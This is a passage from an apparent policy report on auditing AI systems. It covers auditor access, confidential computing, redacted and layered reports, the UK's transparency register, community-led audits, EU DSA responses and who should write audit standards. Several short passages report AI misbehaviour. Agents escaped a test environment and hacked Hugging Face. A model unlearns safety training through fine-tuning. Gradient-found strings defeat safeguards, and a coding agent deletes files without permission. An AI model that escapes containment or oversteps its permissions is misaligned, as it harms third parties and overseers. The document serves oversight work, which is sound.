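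A standard could also include common tests provisionally. A standards body could require every agent to take the same test for cheating, replace some scenarios each time and withdraw the test on a fixed date unless new evidence justified keeping it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division between lasting goals and changing practices. Busy customers and officials may treat a provisional score as a seal of approval, despite any caveats. The test should therefore lead to a published score and a list of the test's known weaknesses, but no certificate, until auditors can show that it predicts how models behave in real use.

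## What must auditors be able to see, and what should they publish?

The six AI companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. What those auditors can achieve depends on what each company lets them see and what they tell the public. An auditor may read every internal document but publish only the word "compliant". Journalists may be free to publish everything they find, but they may have seen no more than an ordinary customer. Lam and colleagues observe that most auditors of algorithms publish neither their procedures nor their results, often because of confidentiality agreements with their clients.

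### From queries to company records

With "black-box" access, auditors can only send a system inputs and study its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words. With "white-box" access, auditors can examine everything inside the model and train it further. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and the company's own test results. Brundage and colleagues would add records of computing use and interviews with staff.

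Auditors can find failures by querying a system, but they can't rule failures out, because nobody can try every input. Queries also don't show how the parts of a system work together. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, which matters if the company later loosens the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

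An auditor with access to a model's internals can use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A program can use them to find inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, including strings of gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Researchers used this method on open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023.

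An auditor can also study activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If an auditor questions the chatbot and finds no flattery, that shows only that it didn't flatter users in the cases tested. The auditor has stronger evidence that it won't if a separate program can't tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal.

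By training a model further, auditors can expose abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed, since a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Auditors can also learn from documents that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers, or that the company's testers found a problem that nobody fixed.

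*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for queries because they give concrete evidence about the system itself, work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. Documents can describe a system that no longer exists. These are good reasons to require queries in every audit, and Casper and colleagues don't suggest dropping them. But their paper mainly reviews techniques and doesn't measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

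### How much does inside access add?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors needed in three simulated audits. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

In one audit, the network estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller networks. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

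In another audit, a dishonest developer sometimes responded to the auditor's input with the model's genuine answer to a different input. The researchers scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. On average, seeing the numerical score behind each answer raised detection by 0.08, and seeing the model's internal layers raised it by another 0.11.

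The last audit looked for lies told by four language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers, the auditor scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one layer, it scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. But the training data contained only lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lie, the average score of auditors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds, more access made the results worse.

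The models in the first two audits were tiny, with five inputs each, and better methods might achieve more with the same access, so the exact figures are a poor basis for a standard. The audits still show that the value of access depends on both the question and the model. From the text of the replies alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on one language model and 0.78 on another. A rule that gave every auditor the same depth of access would therefore give some more than they need and others too little.

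### One rule for access

A standard could instead require enough access for the auditor to discover that a claim is false, even if the company would rather hide it. The rule stays the same, but the access it requires depends on the claim. The claims below are invented.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | Why queries alone fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The welfare model wrongly flags honest claimants at similar rates in both groups | Its decisions on claims the auditor selects, and the investigators' findings | They don't show which claims were honest |
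| The video recommender doesn't try to maximise teenagers' viewing time | Code, the goal used in training and internal experiments | The same videos could appear for other reasons |
| The developer removed private medical records from the training data | The training data | The model may hold records that it never repeats in tests |
| The coding agent can't write a working computer virus, even if a customer retrains it | Permission to retrain the model | The ability may stay hidden until someone retrains it |
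| The developer delays a release if a model crosses its danger threshold | Test results, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff | They show nothing about how the company made the decision |

Brundage and colleagues make access proportional to the audit's scope and level of assurance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could trade one resource for another. For example, a company that won't open its model might let the auditor run many more queries. That would be reasonable for measuring a gap between groups but useless for catching a developer that swaps answers. A standard could allow such trades if the auditor cites evidence that the substitute works for the specific claim, but without that evidence the auditor should narrow the claim.

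In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of the non-profit's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They received more than a thousand transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, which let them reconstruct much of the attack. But they couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues, so they had little means of finding out what in its training had led to the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data in such cases.

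For now, auditors' access to frontier models depends largely on what developers agree to. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Auditors can't force a company to cooperate, but a standard can require auditors to publish what they asked for and what the company refused.

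### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and build cheaper copies of a model. Someone with the weights could run the model itself.

Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run analyses on the developer's computers without letting them copy the model's weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model and data. The welfare office could protect claimants' privacy in the same way. The auditor would write the analysis using invented claimants, and the office would run it on real records and release only the totals for each group. An auditor should watch the run, because the office could otherwise use a different file.

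Such interfaces are hard to design because an auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights from results that look harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who number more than 300 and come from about 80 countries, already inspect nuclear facilities in person. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. The auditors would have to check the summaries, because an AI system can leave out important details.

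In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, whose staff work inside the company. AI companies fear that these staff could take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer might protect secrets but would also make staff less willing to speak openly. The ban would make it harder for auditors to compare companies. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

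Confidential computing could reduce the need for trust. It runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read, and can produce a signed record of what ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. Auditors can verify that the agency used the configuration it declared, while applicants can't learn the scoring rules and tailor their applications to them. The technique doesn't show whether the rules are fair, so an independent reviewer still has to read them.

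### What belongs in the public report?

Outsiders can't interpret a verdict without knowing how the auditor reached it. The DNA software reports left out details as basic as the range of samples tested, and the EU's template for platform audits produced reports that look alike but are based on different methods. The table shows the necessary fields, filled in for an invented audit of a coding agent.

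| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | How the agent handles files; not its resistance to attackers, and not the company's other products |
| Version and dates | Version 5.1 with standard settings, tested 1 to 19 June 2026 |
| Criterion | Deletes something without permission in fewer than 0.1% of tasks, at 95% confidence; figure from an industry profile |
| Methods | 3,000 different tasks, chosen by the auditor, on a copy of a company's computer system |
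| Access | Queries, source code and incident logs; the company refused access to activations |
| Results | Deletions without permission in two tasks; criterion not met |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable, for ordinary office work |
| Financial ties | The company paid $250,000; the auditor did no other work for it |
| Limits on use | No evidence for hospitals or factories; the verdict lapses if the company changes the model or adds a tool |

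Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit without a description of the auditor's access and methods. If the report doesn't say what access the auditor had, a reader may assume that the auditor looked inside the model and found nothing.

The entry on financial ties should cover more than the fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no fee from OpenAI but spent about $400,000 worth of free credits on its models. METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage future investigations had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't measure that influence, but few would have known to consider it without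 the disclosure.

### What can an outsider check?

In the invented audit, the agent deleted something without permission in two of 3,000 tasks. That rate, 0.07%, is below the limit of 0.1%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.21% at 95% confidence, so the agent hasn't met the criterion. If a careless auditor passed the agent because 0.07% is below the limit, an outsider could find the mistake only if the report gave the counts.

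| Question | Full report | Redacted report | Bare certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the auditor test the version I use? | Yes or no, from the version and settings | The same, if these details remain | Only if it names the version |
| Does the evidence support the verdict? | A reader can repeat the calculation | Only if the counts remain | No way to tell |
| Do the tasks resemble my work? | A reader can look at them | Perhaps, from a description or samples | No way to tell |
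| Could another auditor repeat the tests? | Yes, with the same access | In part | No |
| Did the company withhold anything? | The report lists refused access | The same, and the cuts if the auditor marks them | No way to tell |

A redacted report can be nearly as useful as a full one or little more useful than a certificate, depending on what is removed. Removing most of the 3,000 tasks and leaving a few samples would be safe, but readers could not check the verdict without knowing how many tasks there were. Researchers found errors in New York's hiring summaries because the summaries included counts.

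METR's report on the OpenAI incident is a good example of redaction. METR states on the first page that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR replaced others with marked paraphrases. Readers know where the evidence is incomplete, but they have to trust that the paraphrases are accurate. They also have to trust METR's statement about the cuts, because OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information.

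### The UK's common form for government algorithms

Public bodies in the UK already use one disclosure form for very different systems. The government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, a year after an algorithm for estimating exam grades unfairly favoured private-school pupils. Public bodies fill in a template on how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions. The completed records, which are self-reports rather than audits, go into a central repository.

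The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). These can include a tool that helps officials decide who qualifies for a benefit, or one that Sutton Council in London uses to analyse sensor data. A 2024 revision more clearly separated information about models from information about datasets, according to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024). Two councils may use the same model on different data, so a reader needs to know about both. The repository also shows which version of the standard each record follows.

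Few organisations used the form at first. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, six from the first two and a half years and 53 from the previous 12 months. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard, and has since extended the duty to some of their associated bodies. *Designing transparency for government AI* later put the total at 125, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* includes 136 records from 73 public bodies. The timing suggests that the obligation increased uptake more than the template did, although officials also improved the form and the repository in 2024.

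By the end of 2025, the government had published a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March of that year. This is an achievement, but the records leave out tools that departments overlooked and tools that are exempt. Councils and most other public bodies outside central government can still choose whether to take part. The number of records also doesn't show whether anyone understands them. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service examined how far the records improve public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*.

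Audit reports could use the same arrangement, with a short common form, a central repository and a link from each system's record to its latest audit. Researchers then wouldn't have to search hundreds of websites, as they did in New York. The repository should also list the systems for which an organisation claims an exemption, so that outsiders can tell a claimed exemption from a missing report.

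### Can layered reports satisfy both sides?

Some secrecy protects the public. A detailed account of how testers broke through an agent's safeguards would help attackers. If an auditor publishes all the test tasks, developers can train their models to pass them. Protecting trade secrets also helps, because a company that expects to lose them will let auditors see as little as possible.

The argument for openness is that auditors also make mistakes and have interests of their own. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea of a "regress of mistrust". If nobody can see how an audit was done, people who distrusted the company will distrust the auditor, who then needs auditing too. Companies also have less reason to fix problems that neither the public nor a regulator knows about.

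Brundage and colleagues propose layered reports. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full version, and everyone else would receive a summary or redacted version. Customers could receive an intermediate version with the settings and precautions they need to use the product safely.

Publishing a finding while withholding sensitive details works well when outsiders can judge the result without those details. Suppose the auditor of a coding agent finds a trick that makes it reveal passwords. The public report can state that the agent has a serious security weakness, whether the company has fixed it, and which feature customers can switch off. Only the company and the regulator need to know the exact trick, which the auditor can publish after the repair. Auditors can likewise publish test tasks in full once they stop using them.

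Layering works less well when the secret information is also the evidence of risk. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and cuts. Suppose a secret training method makes an agent delete files. If only the failure rate is published, customers can manage, but researchers elsewhere won't learn that other models may have the same fault. A regulator could warn other developers if it has staff who can understand the full report, but New York's weak checks on hiring audits show that this isn't guaranteed.

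The people a system affects are often not its customers. If a welfare office used a fraud model, for example, the office would receive the customer version of the audit, while a claimant whose payment was stopped would have only the public version. The public version therefore needs to include the failure rate for each group and explain how to challenge a decision.

It also matters who decides what is cut from an audit report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Yet both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to two people cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work, and that evaluators it has worked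 with before decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek to approve whole reports and that evaluators can disclose when it makes large cuts.

A company doesn't need the right to approve the audit report to protect its trade secrets. A standard could let the company request cuts for security, privacy or trade secrets, but leave the decision to the auditor and send disputes to an independent arbiter. The auditor would mark and explain every cut. Every version would have to include the criteria, the counts, the verdict, any access the company refused and any financial ties. If a cut would make a conclusion misleading, the auditor would have to withdraw that conclusion from the public report and say why.

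## How should an audit lead to less harm?

An audit reduces harm only if the auditor looks for the harms that matter to the people affected and someone acts on the findings. A company can publish a complete and accurate audit report without changing the system. In New York, for example, an employer that discloses a low impact ratio may keep using its hiring tool.

### For whom could the system fail?

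ORCAA, an auditing company that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded in 2016, begins its audits by asking for whom a system could fail. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) describes three steps. The auditor first settles on one use of the system, including who uses it, on whom and for which decisions. The auditor then asks people in each affected group how the system could harm or help them. Finally, the auditor measures these concerns to decide which need a response first.

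How software is used matters because the same software can help one person and hurt another. In *Auditing as policy*, a note for the OECD, O'Neil (2023) gives the example of a score that estimates a person's diabetes risk. A doctor could use it to keep a patient well, but an employer could use it to reject an applicant.

ORCAA records the answers in a grid called the Ethical Matrix, with a row for each group and a column for each concern. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article on ORCAA's methods, explains how the auditors colour the cells. Red marks a grave harm or the breach of a hard limit such as a law, yellow a lesser worry, and green no worry. To judge severity, the auditors consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. An invented grid for the welfare-fraud model might look like this:

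| Group | An honest claim gets flagged | A fraudulent claim gets through | Nobody explains a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants with savings | Yellow: weeks without the payment | Green: no direct effect | Yellow: harder to appeal |
| Honest claimants behind on rent | Red: possible eviction | Green: no direct effect | Red: no time to appeal before eviction |
| The welfare office | Yellow: wasted investigations | Yellow: lost money | Yellow: more complaints |

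The model may make the same number of mistakes in the first two rows, so an auditor who looked only at error rates would miss the difference between them.

The auditor then needs a way to measure each serious concern. O'Neil suggests first writing the concern as a sentence saying that it would be a problem if a certain group had a worse result on a certain outcome. If a hiring tool scores every applicant, the auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, their shares of the top tier or how often they get an interview.

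O'Neil concedes that the method works poorly for something as broad as ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed. Auditors of such systems can only examine the most serious harms, one at a time, such as eating disorders among teenagers who use social media. ORCAA also revises the grid as new groups or concerns appear.

### Audits led by the people affected

At ORCAA, the auditor decides whom to ask. Eticas, a Spanish auditing organisation, also runs "community-led" audits, in which affected people help choose the system, the questions and the methods. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, sets out nine steps. In the first six, the auditor and the community choose a system, study its context, map who is involved, check what data they can get, form alliances and design the method. They then collect data, analyse it and recommend changes. The audit should also fit whatever the community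 plans to do afterwards, such as going to court.

Communities can supply evidence that an auditor can't get alone. Under EU data protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them and pass it to the auditor. But when Eticas audited RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, the people most directly affected were the least aware that it existed. An auditor may therefore have to explain a system before asking the people it affects how it could fail.

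Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how much danger a woman faces after she reports violence by a partner or former partner, and the result influences the protection she gets. According to Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, Eticas asked the Interior Ministry for information and proposed a cooperative audit, but the ministry didn't act on the request. Eticas then audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. A representative of Ana Bella carried out the interviews because the subject was sensitive.

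The auditors interviewed 31 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. They also compared risk scores with a public record of women killed by partners or former partners, to find cases in which the system had underestimated the danger. They reported that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection received it, and that the system tended to underestimate extreme risk for women without children. Police officers can correct a score, but they raised it in only 5% of cases.

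Both parts have limits. Women who are in contact with a support organisation may differ from those who aren't, and 31 interviews can't establish how common a problem is. The homicide records include only women who died, so they can reveal missed danger but not false alarms. Still, the finding about women without children is specific enough for the ministry to test on its own data, though Eticas had no power to make it do so.

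### From a finding to a repair

Someone has to turn each finding into a task. The table shows a procedure that a standard could require for every system, and what should vary with the harm.

| Step | The same for every system | Depends on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Rate how likely the harm is, how many people it affects and how badly, with reasons | What counts as grave, such as an eviction or a lost database |
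| Owner | Name a post with the authority and budget to act | Whether that is the office, its supplier or both |
| Deadline | Set a date and explain any delay in public | Hours for an agent that deletes files, perhaps months to retrain a model |
| Fix or limit on use | State how people are protected until the fix works | Which uses stop, and whether any can continue |
| Retest | Repeat the original test on new data and check for new harms | The number of cases, and who takes part |
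| Disclosure | Publish the finding, the response and the retest | Whether details of a security flaw must wait for the repair |

Limiting how a system is used often protects people sooner than repairing it. In the earlier example, the welfare model flagged 665 honest claims in March. Retraining it could take months, but the office could decide within days to keep paying people while it investigates their claims. The model would make just as many mistakes, but far fewer of them would lead to someone losing their home.

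Crossing a threshold can trigger an investigation instead of an automatic fail. ORCAA helped Colorado's insurance regulator write draft rules on racial discrimination in life insurance. Under these rules, insurers compare refusals and prices between racial groups after accounting for factors such as the type of policy, age and tobacco use. If the remaining difference is both statistically significant and substantial, the insurer must investigate and may then have to correct it. A standard could set this sequence for many systems, while experts in each field decide which factors are legitimate. Their decision matters because accounting for a factor can hide discrimination. In mortgage lending, for instance, accounting for credit scores can remove from the results a racial gap that past discrimination in housing helped to create.

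Retests need as much care as the first test. Suppose the office retrains the welfare model, which now wrongly flags 376 of 5,700 honest claims in group A (6.6%) and 276 of 3,800 in group B (7.3%). The ratio between the two rates has fallen from 2 to 1.1, below the limit of 1.25. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.28, so one month of claims isn't enough to show that the model meets the limit. If a second month gave the same rates, the interval for both months together would be about 0.99 to 1.22, and the model would pass.

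The retest would also show that the repair had done little for claimants as a whole. The model now wrongly flags 652 honest people instead of 665, with 104 fewer in group B but 91 more in group A. Treating the groups equally is worthwhile in itself, but an office that reported only the ratio could seem to have halved the harm. A standard should therefore require the retest to report the total number of people harmed as well as the original metric.

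### What platforms do with recommendations in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to respond to their auditors in writing. Holznagel notes that an auditor must add operational recommendations to any opinion that isn't positive. The platform then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report". For each recommendation, the platform must describe what it will do, or justify a refusal and describe any other measures it has taken. The European Commission's template for these reports has fields for dates, results and an explanation of why each measure achieves compliance, but none for the severity of a finding or the person responsible for fixing it.

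X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) shows that the company followed one of its auditor's recommendations and rejected another. The auditor, FTI Consulting, had found that a contact link led some users to the wrong page, and X fixed it the same month. FTI also recommended strong age verification, because X generally accepted whatever age a user entered. X refused, arguing that minors make up a very small share of its users, that the Commission was still preparing guidelines, and that the technical standard FTI cited allowed companies to collect personal data that the act doesn't let regulators demand.

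X also refused to introduce a process for enforcing its rules consistently on all accounts, including those with many followers. It replied that context matters and that paying users are subject to the same rules. Under "alternative measures" it entered "Not applicable". Because X had to justify its refusals, its arguments are at least on record, where a regulator or critic can test them. The argument about data collection deserves a proper answer, but the reply on enforcement mostly restates X's policy.

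Google responds more cooperatively in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Auditors from EY examined 352 duties across five Google services and reached negative conclusions on 21. Google reports that it has already corrected 18. EY had assessed 11 of the corrections during the audit, and nine of those dealt with findings from the year before. Until the next audit, there is only Google's own account of the other seven. One of those seven concerned notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations officially recognised for their expertise in reporting illegal content. EY had found that YouTube failed to handle three of ten such notices promptly. YouTube changed its process in March 2025, during the audit period, but EY didn't test the new version.

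EY gave Google until 28 February 2026 to deal with the three findings still open, which concerned summaries and translations of terms and conditions. YouTube had failed to publish 23 of its policies in two of the EU's official languages, and it promised to assess them and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". A company could meet that promise without translating anything, so a standard should count a recommendation as accepted only if the company commits to a result and a date in its reply.

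In Google's report, EY found that on three services, two of 30 replies to people who had reported content didn't explain how to challenge the decision. Google blamed human error and updated its staff guidelines and quality checks. EY counts an error rate above 5% as material. By the arithmetic given earlier, a retest of another 30 replies wouldn't rule out such a rate even if it found no errors. EY would need 59 replies without an error.

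Sometimes an audit finds the same problem as the previous one. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub has again refused to verify ages across its whole site. The company argues that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and risk adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this reasoning and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

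A company that rejects an audit recommendation isn't automatically penalised. The Commission has to reach its own legal findings before it can fine anyone, and Albert describes the audits as only part of the factual background. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, but it had not yet ruled on the risk assessments that FTI criticised in 2024. A rule could require the regulator to respond publicly, by a fixed date, whenever a company rejects a recommendation on a serious harm. The question will soon matter to AI developers too, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

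### Do audits change systems?

The best-known evidence comes from facial analysis. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

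| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same test, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not audited | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not audited | 31.4% |

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months of the first results. Systems from the two unaudited companies, Amazon and Kairos, still made many mistakes on darker-skinned women but none on lighter-skinned men. This is good evidence that public audits can prompt quick repairs, especially when they name competing companies side by side. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and five companies are too few to rule out other explanations. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's systems before, so they may also have been improving. The audited companies also knew what kind of test to expect.

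In a more recent case, a court order required a company to reduce a measured harm. In 2022 the US Department of Justice accused Meta of showing housing advertisements to different audiences by race and sex, and Meta settled. California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides by ORCAA, uses the settlement as a model. The settlement's metric compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it. The targets tighten over time, and an independent reviewer checks the results. By the end of 2023, for example, the gap between the two audiences had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of the larger housing advertisements, and no more than 10% for estimated race and ethnicity in 81% of them.

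The reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta met its targets from January to April 2024. The civil penalty was only $115,054, the maximum under the housing law at the time, according to the US Department of Justice. Court oversight, due to last until June 2026, probably gave Meta a stronger reason to comply. Meta also extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement didn't require. These results show that a company can change an algorithm when it has a precise target, repeated checks and court oversight. They are weaker evidence of what audits can achieve without a court, and they don't show that more people found homes. A platform could narrow the gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, much as the retrained welfare model narrowed its gap partly by flagging more honest people in group A.

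The EU reports offer newer but weaker evidence. Nine of Google's corrections addressed findings from its first audit, which suggests that the audits led to changes. Meta (2024) reported five findings from its first audit. It had already fixed two, for instance by letting Facebook Dating users turn off recommendations based on their activity, and was working on the other three, which concerned gaps in its transparency report. But companies write these accounts themselves, and nobody has compared the audited platforms with similar ones that had no audit. Regulators could produce better evidence if a new law phased in audits for hundreds of smaller companies in random order, because researchers could then compare those audited first with those still waiting.

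Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms now measure their child protection against guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which they hadn't done the year before. The guidelines may have influenced the platforms more than the auditors did. The risk reports and audits don't show whether children are any safer.

### Why some problems survive an audit

In these cases, companies readily fixed faults that were specific and cheap to repair, such as a broken link or a missing sentence in a message. They resisted changes that might lose them users, such as age checks. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a regulator or journalist can easily check whether a link has been repaired, and the company loses nothing by repairing it. Scoring companies by the percentage of recommendations they complete would reward them for making the easy fixes and avoiding the harder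 ones, so a standard that uses this measure should require severe findings to be reported separately.

A company may also fix the problem an auditor measured but not similar ones. The facial analysis audits covered one task, telling men from women. A product could do much better on that task and still misjudge people's ages. Auditors can make this less likely by testing related tasks in the retest without announcing them beforehand. Higher accuracy could also help the police track a peaceful protest, and it doesn't settle whether anyone should use the product that way.

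Some findings therefore call for withdrawal. If an employer uses a diabetes score to turn away applicants, a more accurate score would only help it reject more of the people it wants to avoid. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features of its facial analysis service that inferred gender and emotion, four years after it had largely fixed the errors that the first audit found. Withdrawal is also the right response if a harm is grave, no repair has worked in a retest and no limit on use would prevent the harm. None of the DNA software reports discussed earlier used the observed failures to rule out even one type of sample, a much milder step than withdrawal.

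Withdrawing a system can also cause harm. The US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, in May 2023 after screenshots showed it giving harmful diet advice. The association had just closed a staffed helpline that nearly 70,000 people used in 2022, and Tessa was supposed to replace it, so people lost both. An auditor who recommends withdrawal should ask the people affected what they would use instead. Unless the danger is immediate, the organisation should have an answer before it takes the system offline.

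### Should auditors recommend the repair?

Recommendations make an audit more useful. The auditor has just spent weeks studying the failure, and a small welfare office may have nobody else who understands it. Eticas considers recommendations part of the audit because communities need something specific to demand, and EU law requires them. FTI's advice on X's contact link shows that recommendations can work well when the fault is clear.

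The main objection to auditors recommending repairs is that they may have to judge those repairs a year later. Suppose an auditor tells the welfare office to remove postcodes from its model, and the gap between the groups remains. To report this, the auditor would have to admit that the advice was poor, and the office could say that it had followed that advice. Financial auditors face similar conflicts, which is one reason rules limit the consulting services they can sell to the companies they audit.

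The article on ORCAA's methods favours a strict division, in which an audit only raises alerts and other experts try to solve the problems. This division is harder to maintain in practice, because ORCAA also offers to help clients monitor and mitigate risks, and O'Neil says one of the auditor's roles is to design the "cockpit", the set of measurements and warning levels that a company uses to run its system safely. Auditors who design these warning levels have a reason to defend them later.

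Vague advice avoids the conflict but doesn't help much. EY recommended that YouTube "enhance" its process for trusted flaggers, which left YouTube to work out what was wrong. Very detailed advice also means the company can attack the remedy and ignore the fault. FTI found that children could easily lie about their age, but X spent much of its reply on age verification disputing the technical standard that FTI had suggested.

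A standard could let auditors recommend what a repair should achieve and temporary limits on use, but let the company design the repair. The welfare auditor would write that the ratio must fall to 1.25 or less without more honest people losing money, that this must be confirmed on two months of new claims, and that payments should continue in the meantime. The auditor can then judge the outcome without defending a particular technique. If a small organisation needs help with the design, the auditor could give it, as long as someone else does the retest.

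## Who should write the standards and check the auditors?

A rule that stops auditors from judging their own repairs is only useful if someone writes it into a standard and someone else checks that auditors follow it. Legislatures, public agencies, formal standards bodies, and industry or professional groups could each write the standard. They differ in expertise, speed, openness and risk of capture, where the companies subject to a rule gain control over it.

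| Author | Expertise | Speed | Openness | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Broad, with few technical staff | Often years, and slow to amend | Public drafts, hearings and votes | Lobbyists may narrow the law |
| Public agency | Specialists, if it can afford them | Months to a few years | Usually consults and gives reasons | Staff may need companies' goodwill |
| Formal standards body | Experts from many companies and countries | Usually several years | Closed meetings, and often a fee to read the text | Large companies can send the most experts |
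| Industry or professional group | Closest to daily practice | Can be months | Up to the group | High, since members sell audits or undergo them |

Legislators are best placed to decide how much harm is acceptable. Whether honest claimants should lose their welfare payments during an investigation is a political choice, and voters can remove politicians who make it badly. Legislators are less suited to choosing a statistical test, because a flawed test is hard to correct once it is in a statute. An agency can correct a test faster, but it can also introduce the flaw, as New York's consumer department did when it wrote the rule that compares applicants' scores with the median.

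The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and several other countries' institutes use its free testing software. But AISI can't compel companies to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

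Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for firms that audit AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) to certify the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that politicians would first have to widen AISI's mandate. AISI relies on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason not to demand audits that developers dislike, so it would be safer to give it a legal right of access before giving it this role.

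### California's register and designated experts

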